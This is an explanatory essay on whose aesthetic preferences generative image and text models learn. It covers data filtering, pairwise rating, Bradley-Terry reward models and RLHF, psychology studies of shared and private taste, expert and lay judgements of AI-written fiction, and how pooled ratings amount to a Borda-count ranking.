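# Whose taste should a generative model serve? Pooling all raters' preferences or selecting some

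## How do raters' preferences get into a generative model?

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers train it on captioned images, often hundreds of millions or billions of them, and then tune it on human judgements of which pictures are better. They tune language models in a similar way, on human judgements of written answers. The people who supply these judgements are called raters, annotators or labellers, and they disagree with one another. It is disputed whether a developer should merge everybody's judgements, keep only the raters who seem to judge well, or look for raters who share a particular taste.

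*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu et al., 2026) draws about 10,000 prompts from users of Arena, a site where the public votes on the outputs of competing models. One of these prompts is "cat in red moccasins". Suppose two people type it. One wants a photograph of a tabby on a porch, with low sun and shallow focus. The other is making a picture book and wants flat gouache on a white page. Neither says so in the prompt, but the model still has to return an image.

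A model's default output is what it produces when the user doesn't specify a style. Midjourney's help page *Style* describes a "default aesthetic" in several older versions of the company's image generator, and an option that replaces it and applies less "automatic beautification". Anyone who knows about the option can use it. But short prompts leave most of the picture to the default, and Lee, Millon and colleagues observe in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that users of their own image model tend to write short, ambiguous prompts.

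### Choosing what the model learns from

Taste first enters a generative model when the developer chooses its training images, before any rater has seen the model's output. Nobody can look through a billion pictures, so developers score them automatically with an aesthetic predictor, a model that gives each image one number for how attractive it is, usually without regard to any prompt. To build one, someone collects human ratings of pictures, say from 1 to 10, and trains a small model to predict the rating from the image. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open image datasets, built a widely used predictor this way, and researchers at Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on images selected with it, according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026).

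The developer then picks a cut-off. The Meituan LongCat Team (2025), in *LongCat-Image Technical Report*, discard every image that scores below 4.5 on LAION's predictor, a threshold they chose by experiment to remove poor images while keeping enough variety. Lee and colleagues use quality scores only to remove extremely poor images, partly because a blurred photograph may get a low score even when the photographer wanted the blur. *LACON* (2026) describes a method that needs no cut-off. It keeps the low-scoring images and gives the model each image's score as an extra input during training, so that the model learns what high-scoring and low-scoring images look like.

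The mix of training images matters too. The LongCat team limits illustrations, cartoons, anime and other artistic images to about 0.5% of the first stage of training, then raises the share to 2.5% later. The reason is technical, as the team reports that too many drawings early on damage the model's ability to make realistic photographs. But a model trained on this mix will presumably also lean toward photographs when a prompt doesn't specify a medium.

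After this broad training, the model is fine-tuned on a much smaller set of images, and people often look at each one. *Emu* (Dai, Hou and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest account, describing how a team at Meta went from billions of images to 2,000. Automatic filters, including an aesthetic score and signals such as the number of likes, reduced the pool to 200,000. Generalist annotators, instructed to discard mediocre images, cut it to 20,000. Specialists who knew the principles of photography then chose the best 2,000, following a written guideline to favour vibrant colours, strong contrast and light from an angle, and to avoid monochromatic images. Dai and colleagues call the criterion "subjective and culturally dependent", and add that the same procedure would probably work for other aesthetics.

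Whoever writes such a guideline is a selector, meaning the person or team that decides which raters, ratings or images count. A selector can do this without inspecting anything by hand, by choosing what to score and setting the minimum scores. For example, *SeFi-Image* (2026) reports a fine-tuning set of around 650,000 images, each of which had to pass minimum scores for aesthetics, composition and subject clarity, among other things.

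### Comparing outputs in pairs

Next, the raters judge the model's own outputs. In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees a prompt and two outputs and picks the better one. Asking for a choice avoids the problem that raters may use numerical scales differently, so that one person's 7 is another person's 5.

Developers get their pairs in different ways. Arena's come from members of the public who vote on the site. Lee and colleagues start with pairs that they generate automatically, then calibrate the model on comparisons collected entirely in house, from people who know its strengths and quirks. The LongCat team have annotators score six images per prompt from 1 to 5, throw away the 3s, and pair the high scorers with the low ones. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes pairs in which automatic scorers, rather than people, choose the winner. At least one of those scorers, HPSv3, learned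 from earlier human comparisons, so those raters' taste still influences the new model.

A pile of choices is not yet something a computer can optimise. The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula which assumes that every output has a single score and that all the choices come from one noisy judge, who usually picks the higher-scoring output but sometimes doesn't. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two images made from the same prompt. Then

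P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

or, after dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)),

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The second version shows that the probability depends only on the gap between the scores. If A scores 1 point more than B, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Adding ten points to every image's score changes none of these probabilities, so a score of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with another image's score for the same prompt.

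Nobody knows the scores in advance, so the developer infers them from the choices by training a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an output and returns a score. These scores later guide the training of the generator. For each recorded choice, the training procedure computes the probability that the current scores give to the winner and imposes a penalty equal to minus its logarithm. The penalty is about 0.31 if the winner's score is 1 point above the loser's and about 1.31 if it is 1 point below, and the procedure shifts the scores more in the second case. After training on enough choices, the reward model can score pictures no rater has seen. Ban and colleagues trained theirs on about 5 million Arena votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on the outputs of more than a hundred models.

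### Tuning the generator

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model scores the generator's outputs in place of the raters. Training then makes the high-scoring kind more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Contractors first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked its outputs. For images, Ban and colleagues generate 24 pictures per prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average.

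*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for language models that leaves out the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation trains the generator on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of each preferred output relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline. It still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but replaces the score with how much more likely an output has become compared with the frozen copy.

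Many image models also use a language model to rewrite short prompts into long ones, which can determine much of the default output before the generator starts. "Cat in red moccasins" might become a paragraph about fur, lenses and evening light. Lee and colleagues train their rewriter partly on scores for the resulting images. They found that it could drift toward a single safe style, so they added a reward for variety among images from the same prompt. They also nudged it slightly toward photographic language for prompts that should produce photographs, which required someone to judge which prompts those were.

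Raters also evaluate the finished model. Dai and colleagues showed annotators two images side by side. Five annotators judged each pair for visual appeal with the caption hidden, and three judged faithfulness to the caption with it visible. Arena runs blind votes between models and turns the results into a public ranking. A developer who wants to climb that ranking has a reason to please the people who vote in it. For Ban and colleagues, who work at Arena or with it, the site's voters both supplied the training data and evaluated the finished model.

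### Goals with and without a checkable answer

So far "better" has covered two kinds of goal. For some, we can check whether the image meets the goal: whether the sign spells the word the user asked for, whether the hands have five fingers, or whether there is a cat in red moccasins. For others, such as style, mood and composition, the prompt often gives no answer to check against. Lee and colleagues make roughly the same distinction, calling aesthetic rewards "inherently subjective" while prompt following and legible text "can be checked against the user's stated intent".

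Developers increasingly train for the two kinds of goal separately. Ban and colleagues had a language model break each training prompt into yes-or-no questions, about 18 per prompt on average, which a second model answers from the generated image. The questions depend on one another, so if there are no moccasins in the picture, the question about their colour fails automatically. The share of yes answers serves as one reward, alongside another learned from votes. The LongCat team likewise use separate reward models for human preference, accurate text and distortion.

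A plain vote mixes judgments of correctness with judgments of taste. A rater may pick one picture of a cat over another because the other cat has five legs or because they prefer the lighting, but the vote records only the choice.

The line between what can be checked and what is a matter of taste also depends on the prompt. Style becomes checkable when the user names one, as in another Arena prompt that asks for Seattle in the manner of Richard Scarry, the children's illustrator. Ban and colleagues had a language model sort their prompts by how much room each leaves for unrequested additions. It labelled 3,140 as strict ("top down pixel trader space ship with no background"), 4,443 as neutral and 2,405, including the moccasins prompt, as open. They penalise unrequested additions only in the strict group. When two of the authors sorted 400 prompts by hand, their labels matched the automatic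 ones 77.8% of the time, so how much a prompt leaves open is partly a judgement call too.

### Pooling, competence filtering and taste selection

Pooling means merging many raters' judgements into one dataset and either not recording who gave which or not using that information. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe the rater's identity in such data as "hidden context" because it affects the choices but the reward model never receives it. A 73% preference for one picture could then come from similar raters who each choose it 73% of the time, or from a group in which 73% always choose it and 27% never do. The Bradley-Terry model assigns the same 1-point gap between the pictures' scores in both cases.

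A competence filter is any rule that admits, drops or weights raters by how well the selector thinks they judge. Ban and colleagues removed careless voters before training. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors based on a screening test, and wrote that the result reflects the preferences of "a specific group of people" rather than human values at large. Developers commonly pool the remaining raters' preferences, so the same model often involves both selection and pooling.

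Taste selection means choosing raters, or instructing them, so that their judgements express a particular aesthetic. For example, Meta's guideline against monochrome requires raters to reject black-and-white photographs, even if they can judge them very well. Krea, whose developers object to image models that offer only a "single polished default", uses in-house raters. Such raters are harder to classify because they know the model well, which suggests competence, but may also share a taste.

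Like a voting system, each of these policies is a rule for turning many people's preferences into one ordering. An and Du (2026) review work on this parallel in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* and write that machine-learning systems often contain such rules "without explicit normative scrutiny".

An invented example shows how much the policies' results can differ. Suppose 100 raters compare the photograph of the cat with the gouache, and 60 choose the photograph. Pooling all the votes puts the photograph ahead by ln(60/40), or about 0.4 points. Now suppose the photograph was on the left, and a check finds that 20 of the raters clicked on the left-hand image every time. A competence filter drops them, which leaves 40 votes for each image and reduces the gap to zero. A developer who sells software for picture books might instead ask ten children's illustrators, nine of whom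 choose the gouache. That puts the gouache ahead by ln(9/1), or about 2.2 points.

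## How much do people's tastes differ?

In the invented vote over the cat, some raters who chose the losing picture may have clicked carelessly, and some may have thought the two pictures about equally good. Others may prefer the losing picture and would choose it again next week. Only this last group has a different taste, and one round of votes can't separate them from the rest. Psychologists who study beauty address this problem by asking the same people twice.

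### Shared and private taste

Hönekopp (2006) applied this method to faces in *Once More*. In his example, the faces of Peter, Paul and Mary get average attractiveness ratings of 3, 4 and 5 on a 7-point scale. Anne rates them 3, 4 and 7 both times she is asked. Her unusual liking for Mary is private taste, meaning a repeated departure from the average. If she had given Mary a 5 the second time, her first rating would look more like noise. Jessica rates the three faces 1, 2 and 3. Her ranking matches the average, but her ratings are lower, either because she uses the scale more strictly or because she finds all three less attractive than most people do.

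We can write each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + face + judge + (judge × face) + noise

The face term is how far a face's average rating, with all judges counted equally, is above or below the overall average. The judge term is how generous a judge is, which is −2 for Jessica. The judge × face term is what remains of a judge's opinion of a particular face after we allow for the other two terms, provided it recurs in the second session. Whatever doesn't recur is noise.

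The next step is to estimate the variance of each term, a measure of how widely it is spread. If the face term varies a lot, the judges agree on which faces are attractive, and this is shared taste. If the judge × face term varies a lot, they have stable disagreements, and this is private taste. Hönekopp compares the two with what he calls a beholder index, which is the private share of stable taste:

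private share = V(judge × face) / (V(judge × face) + V(face))

A share of 0 would mean that everyone has the same standard, and a share of 1 that there is no common standard. Hönekopp also computes a version that counts a judge's generosity as private taste, which gives higher figures. But a generous judge and a strict one can still pick the same image from a pair, so the version above fits pairwise choices better.

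In his first experiment, 31 people rated photographs of 77 faces twice, a week apart. The face term accounted for 34% of the variance in the ratings and the judge × face term for 33%, so the private share was 0.49. He then tried to increase the private share by having Asian, Black and white judges rate Asian, Black and white faces, and it was 0.56. In a third experiment, with 100 students as judges, it was 0.44. On this measure, about half of people's stable taste in faces is individual rather than shared.

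Many researchers had reported that people largely agree about faces, usually on the evidence of Cronbach's alpha. This statistic estimates how well one panel's average ratings would match those of another panel of the same size, and it rises with the number of judges. If the ratings of 80 judges correlate with one another at only 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, alpha is still 0.90. In Hönekopp's first experiment, alpha was 0.95, although two judges' ratings correlated at only about 0.40 on average. Similarly, the averages in a dataset of millions of votes on images might hardly change if someone collected it again, but that wouldn't show that most individuals share the average preferences.

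A low correlation between judges doesn't prove that taste is private, because people don't agree perfectly even with themselves. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* compares how well people agree with each other and with themselves. When people rated unfamiliar faces on gender, their own first and second ratings correlated at 0.87 and different people's ratings at 0.79, so nearly everything stable in their judgements was shared. For how dominant a face looked, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37, so private taste could account for much more of what was stable.

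### Faces, landscapes and artworks

The private share is much larger for abstract art than for faces. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women rate 100 men's faces and 100 abstract paintings twice, a week apart. Among the half who rated by their own taste, the private share was 0.36 for faces and 0.74 for paintings. The participants' first and second ratings of the paintings correlated at about 0.71, against 0.80 for faces, so they weren't answering at random. But two different women's ratings of the paintings correlated at only about 0.2.

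Leder and colleagues chose some paintings that people tend to like and some that they tend to dislike, which should have made shared taste easier to find. But most participants were psychology students who knew little about art, so the result may not hold for art professionals.

Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, compared five kinds of image. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, recalculated agreement from the study's open data by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. The correlation was 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, 0.40 for the interiors of buildings, 0.38 for their exteriors and 0.31 for artworks. Correlations between two individuals would be lower, because averaging the other people's ratings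 removes most of their individual quirks. Chamberlain (2022), in *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, reports the same order on a different scale, with agreement of 66% for faces, 29% for landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for art.

In a second experiment, Vessel and colleagues asked the same participants about landscapes and the exteriors of buildings. People agreed with one another more about the landscapes, though each person's own judgments were equally consistent for both. So vaguer opinions about buildings don't fully explain the lower agreement.

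The reason people agree more about natural things is less certain. In *Beautiful nature* (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, 2018), Vessel suggests that judgements of faces and landscapes are more likely to affect daily decisions, which would lead people to value similar features. Bruder and colleagues tried to extend the idea to voices. They had 62 people rate recordings of 22 singers, and expected the most agreement about lullabies, less about pop and the least about opera. Instead, listeners agreed about as much on opera as on lullabies, and less on pop. The explanation may therefore not apply to sound, even if the pattern for pictures is real.

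Another explanation is that people agree when pictures mean the same thing to them. *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns* describes an earlier study in which Vessel and Rubin found more agreement about real-world images than about abstract ones, which they attributed to shared associations. Chamberlain reports the agreement as 46% for real-world images and 20% for abstract ones.

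If this is right, choosing between two generated images may be more like choosing between two abstract paintings than between two landscapes. Two outputs for the same prompt usually show the same subject, such as a cat in red moccasins, so the rater mostly has style left to choose by. This comparison is a guess, as none of these experiments used generated images.

There is better evidence that the private share depends on which options people compare. Hönekopp reran his analysis on the faces with middling average ratings, and then on those with the highest and lowest. The private share was 0.84 for the middling faces and 0.35 for the extreme ones. The variance due to private taste barely differed (0.64 and 0.68), but the variance due to shared taste rose from 0.13 to 1.26. Individual preferences therefore mattered relatively more when the faces were similar in shared appeal.

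Judging by the report's cat example, I expect personal taste to decide more of raters' votes as generators improve. When one cat has five legs and the other has four, nearly all raters will choose the second. When both are well drawn, they differ less in the ways everyone cares about, so raters could disagree more about a better model's outputs even if their tastes haven't changed.

### The limit on a single reward score

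A reward model trained on pooled ratings gives an image the same score for everybody. Suppose a developer collects unlimited ratings and trains a reward model that predicts the average liking for every image perfectly. How well would its scores match the taste of one person, chosen at random? From the definition of the private share, and setting noise aside, it follows that

correlation between score and one person's liking = √(1 − private share)

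With the estimates from Leder and colleagues, this comes to 0.80 for faces and 0.51 for abstract paintings. We can also turn it into the chance that the score picks the image the person really prefers out of a random pair. If likings follow a bell curve, that chance is

1/2 + arcsin(correlation) / π

This gives just under 80% for faces and about 67% for abstract paintings, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For Hönekopp's middling faces, with a private share of 0.84, it gives about 63%. These percentages are calculated from the psychologists' estimates, and nobody measured them on a reward model. But they illustrate why a reward model that predicts only two thirds of people's choices may already be close to the limit for a single score.

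More raters would make the estimate of the average more precise, but they wouldn't raise this limit, which already assumes a perfect estimate. To do better, the model needs information about the user, which it might get from the prompt (if the user asks for gouache, for example) or from the user's earlier choices.

The limit concerns how often the score picks the wrong image, and each wrong pick counts the same however much it matters to the user. Someone who slightly prefers the gouache may be perfectly happy with the photograph, while someone illustrating a picture book may find the photograph useless.

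A developer could try to reduce private taste by telling raters to ignore their own. Leder and colleagues tried this with the other half of their participants, who had to rate each picture as they thought people in general would. The private share fell from 0.36 to 0.27 for faces, but only from 0.74 to 0.68 for paintings. Participants disagreed about what the public likes in abstract art nearly as much as they disagreed about the art itself. Their average guess about other people's taste matched what people actually liked almost perfectly for faces (a correlation of 0.98), but rather poorly for paintings (0.64). An instruction to "judge for the typical user" may therefore work for portraits but fail for style.

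### Trained readers and the public

With writing, we have less evidence about individuals and more about how groups differ. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared readers with literary training to readers without it. The first group was 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, which award the usual graduate degree in creative writing. The second was 516 college-educated people from Britain and the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants.

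The 28 writers produced excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. They worked from 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the excerpt should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which their developers have since replaced, received the same material in a prompt. This gave 150 pairs of one human and one AI excerpt. Three of the experts and 19 general readers judged each pair without knowing which excerpt was written by AI, and no expert judged their own work. For writing quality, they chose the better-written excerpt. For stylistic fidelity, they also saw the real author's passage and chose the excerpt closer to it.

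The groups disagreed about quality. Chakrabarty and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.13 for the experts, which strongly favours the human excerpts, and 1.82 for the general readers, which favours the AI. A ratio of 1 would mean no preference. These figures need some care, because they compare the odds of choosing the AI excerpt with the odds of choosing the human one. In a choice between two excerpts, one set of odds is the other turned upside down. If p is the chance of choosing the AI excerpt, then

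odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

The odds ratios are squares of the odds of choosing the AI excerpt, so they make preferences look more extreme than they are. The experts' ratio of 0.13 means that they chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time, and the general readers' ratio of 1.82 means that they chose it about 57% of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which a similarly small majority, 54% of more than 86,000 readers, preferred the AI passages.

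The table gives the study's results for both questions, including those for the fine-tuned models described below. The percentages for prompted text are converted from the odds ratios, and those for fine-tuned text are the study's own estimates.

| Readers and question | Prompted: odds ratio | AI chosen | Kappa | Fine-tuned: odds ratio | AI chosen | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
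| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Experts, fidelity | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
| General readers, fidelity | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

Kappa measures how much the readers within a group agree with one another, after subtracting the agreement we'd expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

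Kappa is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce. Chakrabarty and colleagues use Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters. Suppose two experts ignore the text and each pick the human excerpt at random 73% of the time. They'll both pick the human excerpt in 53.3% of cases and the AI excerpt in 7.3%, so they'll agree about 61% of the time by chance. If the two categories are "human" and "AI", a kappa of 0.41 means two experts agreed on about 77% of the pairs. For the general readers, chance agreement is about 51%, and a kappa of 0.08 means they agreed on about 55%.

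Low kappa is ambiguous in the same way as the losing votes for the cat. The general readers may have had stable but different tastes, or they may have had no strong opinion and guessed. Chakrabarty and colleagues favour the first explanation, and they took precautions against carelessness, such as excluding people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. But to measure private taste, they would have needed the same readers to judge the same pairs again, as Hönekopp's judges did. The choices weren't all noise, though, since the group chose the AI excerpts more often than chance would explain.

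### After training on an author's books

Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using the author's complete works except the passages that the writers and models had to emulate. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, which the researchers paired with the three human-written excerpts emulating the same author.

The experts now preferred the AI excerpts too, choosing them 58% of the time for quality and 74% for fidelity. The general readers' preference grew to 70% and 80%. The gap between the groups on quality shrank from about 31 points to 12 but was still statistically significant. The study collected many judgements but used only 30 AI excerpts, so it is somewhat narrower than it looks.

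Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report that a smaller gap between experts and lay judges remained after fine-tuning. Three experts and five lay judges read each pair, and each group decided by majority. With prompting alone, the experts chose the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs and the lay judges in 44.0%, a gap of 38.7 points. After fine-tuning, the experts chose the AI excerpt in 62.2% of pairs and the lay judges in 68.9%, a gap of 6.7 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

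The two papers almost certainly report the same expert judgements, so they aren't independent tests of expert taste. Both describe 28 writers, the same 50 authors, 150 and 90 pairs, and three experts per pair. They give the same ethics approval number, and the experts' kappas match to two decimal places. The lay panels differ in size (131 people in one paper and 516 in the other) and in kappa, but some or all of the 131 may be among the 516.

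The gaps of 6.7 and 12 points probably differ because the papers count differently. A majority verdict is the same for a 3–2 split as for a 5–0 split, and 90 verdicts per group are too few to detect a modest difference. The analysis of individual choices uses more of the information, so I'd trust it more on whether the gap closed. Both analyses show that it narrowed a lot. Some of the narrowing may come from the change from 50 authors and three models to 30 authors and one model, rather than from fine-tuning.

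Lay and expert judges tended to give different written reasons for their preferences. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay judges often praised writing that "flows well" or is easy to follow, and mentioned emotional impact in general terms. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against 79 for lay judges, and more often quoted particular lines. They discussed the narrator's point of view, imagery and syntax, and objected to repetition and overwriting. Individuals didn't always fit these patterns. One expert said in a later interview that they had been "looking primarily for just readability", and worried that they had passed over more unusual writing.

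### Do experts see more, or did they learn the same preferences?

Perhaps the experts agree because their training helps them notice things that other readers miss. Or perhaps it has taught them to like the same things. The first explanation would make their agreement a sign of competence, and the second would make it a shared taste. (Whether better perception would entitle anyone to more weight is a separate question.)

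The results on fidelity favour perception as the explanation for the difference between the groups. Readers could compare the excerpts with a passage by the real author. On the prompted text, general readers split almost evenly and barely agreed with one another (kappa 0.10), while experts agreed much more (0.58). After fine-tuning, general readers chose the AI excerpt 80% of the time and their kappa rose to 0.26. This suggests that general readers could recognise an author's style when one excerpt was clearly closer to it, and that experts could also recognise it when the difference was smaller.

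Chakrabarty and colleagues also ran the excerpts through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. It identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-generated, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The higher a prompted excerpt's AI score, the less likely the experts were to choose it, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. Pangram doesn't share the experts' literary training, so they were evidently responding to something in the text. Loyalty to human authors can't explain their agreement either, because they didn't know who had written what, and their kappa on quality rose from 0.41 to 0.67 when they switched to preferring the AI.

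General readers were much less put off by machine-like text, which could be because they didn't notice the clichés or because they noticed them and didn't mind. Chakrabarty and Dhillon quote a lay judge who complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for very long sentences. The judge noticed the long sentences but either disliked them or didn't know they were part of Wallace's style.

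The experts' backgrounds make shared schooling hard to rule out. All 28 were between 25 and 35 and lived in the United States, and 27 had completed or were studying for an MFA. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl on how American writing programmes spread principles such as "Show, don't tell". When two experts separately criticised an imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining too much, they may have spotted a real fault, but it is also one that writers taught this principle learn to look for. Because the same 28 people wrote the human excerpts, each expert was also judging the work of peers with similar training.

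Research on images gives some reason to think experience shapes this kind of agreement. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* examines how typical each person's taste is and, for abstract images, attributes the differences entirely to environment, including the environment family members share. A twin study described in Neuroscience News' *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder* likewise traces disagreements about faces mostly to experiences unique to each person. But neither study tested literary training, which could improve perception as easily as it could instil preferences.

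For fidelity, then, I think better perception is the more likely explanation. For quality, we still can't separate better perception from different taste. A useful experiment would add an equally trained panel from a different tradition, such as editors of romance novels, and ask both panels to mark the clichés before choosing the better excerpt. If they marked the same phrases but chose different excerpts, we'd know they saw the same things and valued them differently.

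## What does a model learn from everyone's pooled ratings?

When raters disagree about style, a reward model trained on their pooled votes still has to give each image one score, so some rule must turn the disagreement into a ranking, even if the developer never chose one. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if the training data leave out who cast each vote, Bradley-Terry training ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average win rate against the alternatives.

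The theorem covers any kind of output. It matters for images because developers often use Bradley-Terry to train image reward models, as *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) notes.

### Ranking by wins

In a Borda election, every voter ranks the candidates. With four candidates, a voter's first choice gets 3 points, the second 2, the third 1 and the last none. The points on one ballot equal the number of rivals that the voter puts below the candidate, so pairwise comparisons give the same totals. Write p(A, B) for the share of raters who prefer output A to output B. Then

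Borda score of A = sum of p(A, B) over all other outputs B

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the average instead of the sum, which doesn't change the order.

To see why Bradley-Terry training produces this order, consider what is true when training finishes. If an image had won more often than its score predicts, raising the score would improve the fit. So at the best fit, each image's predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, must equal its actual wins. With σ(x) short for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), this means

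sum over B of σ(r(A) − r(B)) = sum over B of p(A, B)

Adding half a win to both sides, as if A had also competed against itself, makes the left side the same function of the score for every image, and that function rises with the score. An image with more actual wins must therefore have a higher score, so the scores rank images by total wins, which is Borda count.

The theorem assumes that every pair of images is equally likely to be compared, that votes are unlimited, and that each image has its own freely adjustable score. Real reward models are networks that score images by their features, and a particular image may appear in only one or two comparisons. The theorem is therefore probably a better guide to how a reward model ranks kinds of image, such as bold photographs and line drawings, than to how it ranks two particular images. In a small simulation with artificial preferences, Siththaranjan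 and colleagues found that the learned scores followed Borda count closely.

### How a compromise can win

Suppose raters compare four images made from the same prompt: a bold fashion photograph (F), a glossy compromise (G), a dull image (X) and a line drawing (M). From best to worst, 60% of the raters rank them F, G, X, M, and the other 40% rank them M, G, X, F. The table shows the share of raters who prefer the image in each row to the image in each column.

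| | F | G | X | M | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, bold photograph | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| G, glossy compromise | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| X, dull image | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| M, line drawing | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 1.2 |

G gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer F to it. F would win a majority vote against any of the other three images. G scores higher than F because everyone prefers G to X, the dull image, while only 60% prefer F to X.

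If the developer never shows X to anyone, the totals become 1.2 for F, 1.0 for G and 0.8 for M. The bold photograph now wins, even though no rater's preferences have changed.

X doesn't have to disappear completely for the winner to change. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to the case where some outputs appear more often than others. Each win counts in proportion to how often that opponent appears. In the example, F wins if X appears less than half as often as each of the other images, and G wins if X appears more often than that. The problem remains even with unlimited data.

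Adding images can also hurt the compromise, G. If we add a weaker copy of F, the bold photograph, fans of F rank the copy second and fans of the line drawing rank it last. All raters prefer F to the copy, but only 40% prefer G to it, so F now leads G by 2.8 points to 2.4. Borda count therefore doesn't always favour the middle option.

Shirali and colleagues checked how often this reversal might happen with real opinions, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups of respondents liked each answer, then varied how often each answer would come up in comparisons. This could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top answer for 136. For half of those 306, moving less than 23% of the probability from some answers to others was enough. On a question about how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle for their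 next purchase, the Borda winner was only the second or third preference of each political group. These are survey answers rather than pictures, but they suggest that the effect isn't limited to carefully invented examples.

Raters' comparisons of generated images depend on which models made the images and which pairs the developer shows. As generators improve, raters will see fewer dull images, so the same people with the same tastes could produce a different default style.

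Developers can pool ratings without using Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the same win rates are enough to count how many rivals each image beats by majority. F wins by that count. But nobody can work out from pooled pairwise votes how many raters put each image first, because two groups with different favourites can produce identical win rates.

### Scores that cannot match the votes

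The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores for the four images are about 0.54 for G, 0.32 for F, −0.32 for M and −0.54 for X. These scores imply that 45% of raters prefer F to G, when 60% actually do, and that 74% prefer G to X, when all of them do. Training matched each image's total wins but got the individual comparisons wrong.

The problem would remain without the dull image. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a simple test for whether any set of scores can match a set of votes exactly. The test adds up the logarithms of the odds for each comparison around a loop of images. An exact match is possible only if every loop sums to zero.

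F beats G by 60 to 40, so F's score should exceed G's by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. G beats M by the same margin, so its score should exceed M's by the same amount. F's score should then be about 0.81 higher than M's, which implies that 69% of raters prefer F to M. Only 60% do, so no three scores can reproduce these votes.

The raters in this example always choose the image they prefer, but the problem can arise even when they don't. Shirali and colleagues prove that a single Bradley-Terry model can't in general represent a mixture of people, even if each person follows a Bradley-Terry model perfectly. A single pair of images never causes a conflict, because for any split of the votes there is a gap in scores that matches it. A dataset with only two images per prompt could therefore hide the problem, at least within each prompt.

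When an exact fit is impossible, training leaves larger errors on pairs that raters seldom compared. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that if preferences don't fit a Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting scores depend on how the developer sampled the outputs. A developer can instead learn separate scores for different groups of raters, as *MiCRo* (2025) does, or a range of scores for each output.

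### How much each rater cares

So far it may seem obvious that G's victory is a mistake. But that depends on how much people like it. Let a rater's favourite style be worth 1 to them, the opposite style 0, and G some amount u to everyone. The average values are then

F: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

G: u

If u is 0.3, most people find the compromise disappointing, and always producing F would be better on average. If u is 0.9, G is nearly as good as each person's favourite, and choosing F would give 60% of people a small improvement while giving the rest something they don't want at all. The rankings are identical in both cases, so we can't use them to determine whether the compromise is a mistake.

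According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, Borda count handles this missing information by replacing how much each person likes an image with the image's position among the images compared, then averaging those positions. G beats two of its three rivals in everyone's ranking, so it scores 2/3. F is at the top for 60% of people and at the bottom for 40%, so it averages 0.6 and loses. Without X, G beats one of two rivals and its score falls to 1/2, below F's 0.6. Training in effect estimates G's worth as 2/3 or 1/2, depending on whether the dull image X was in the set.

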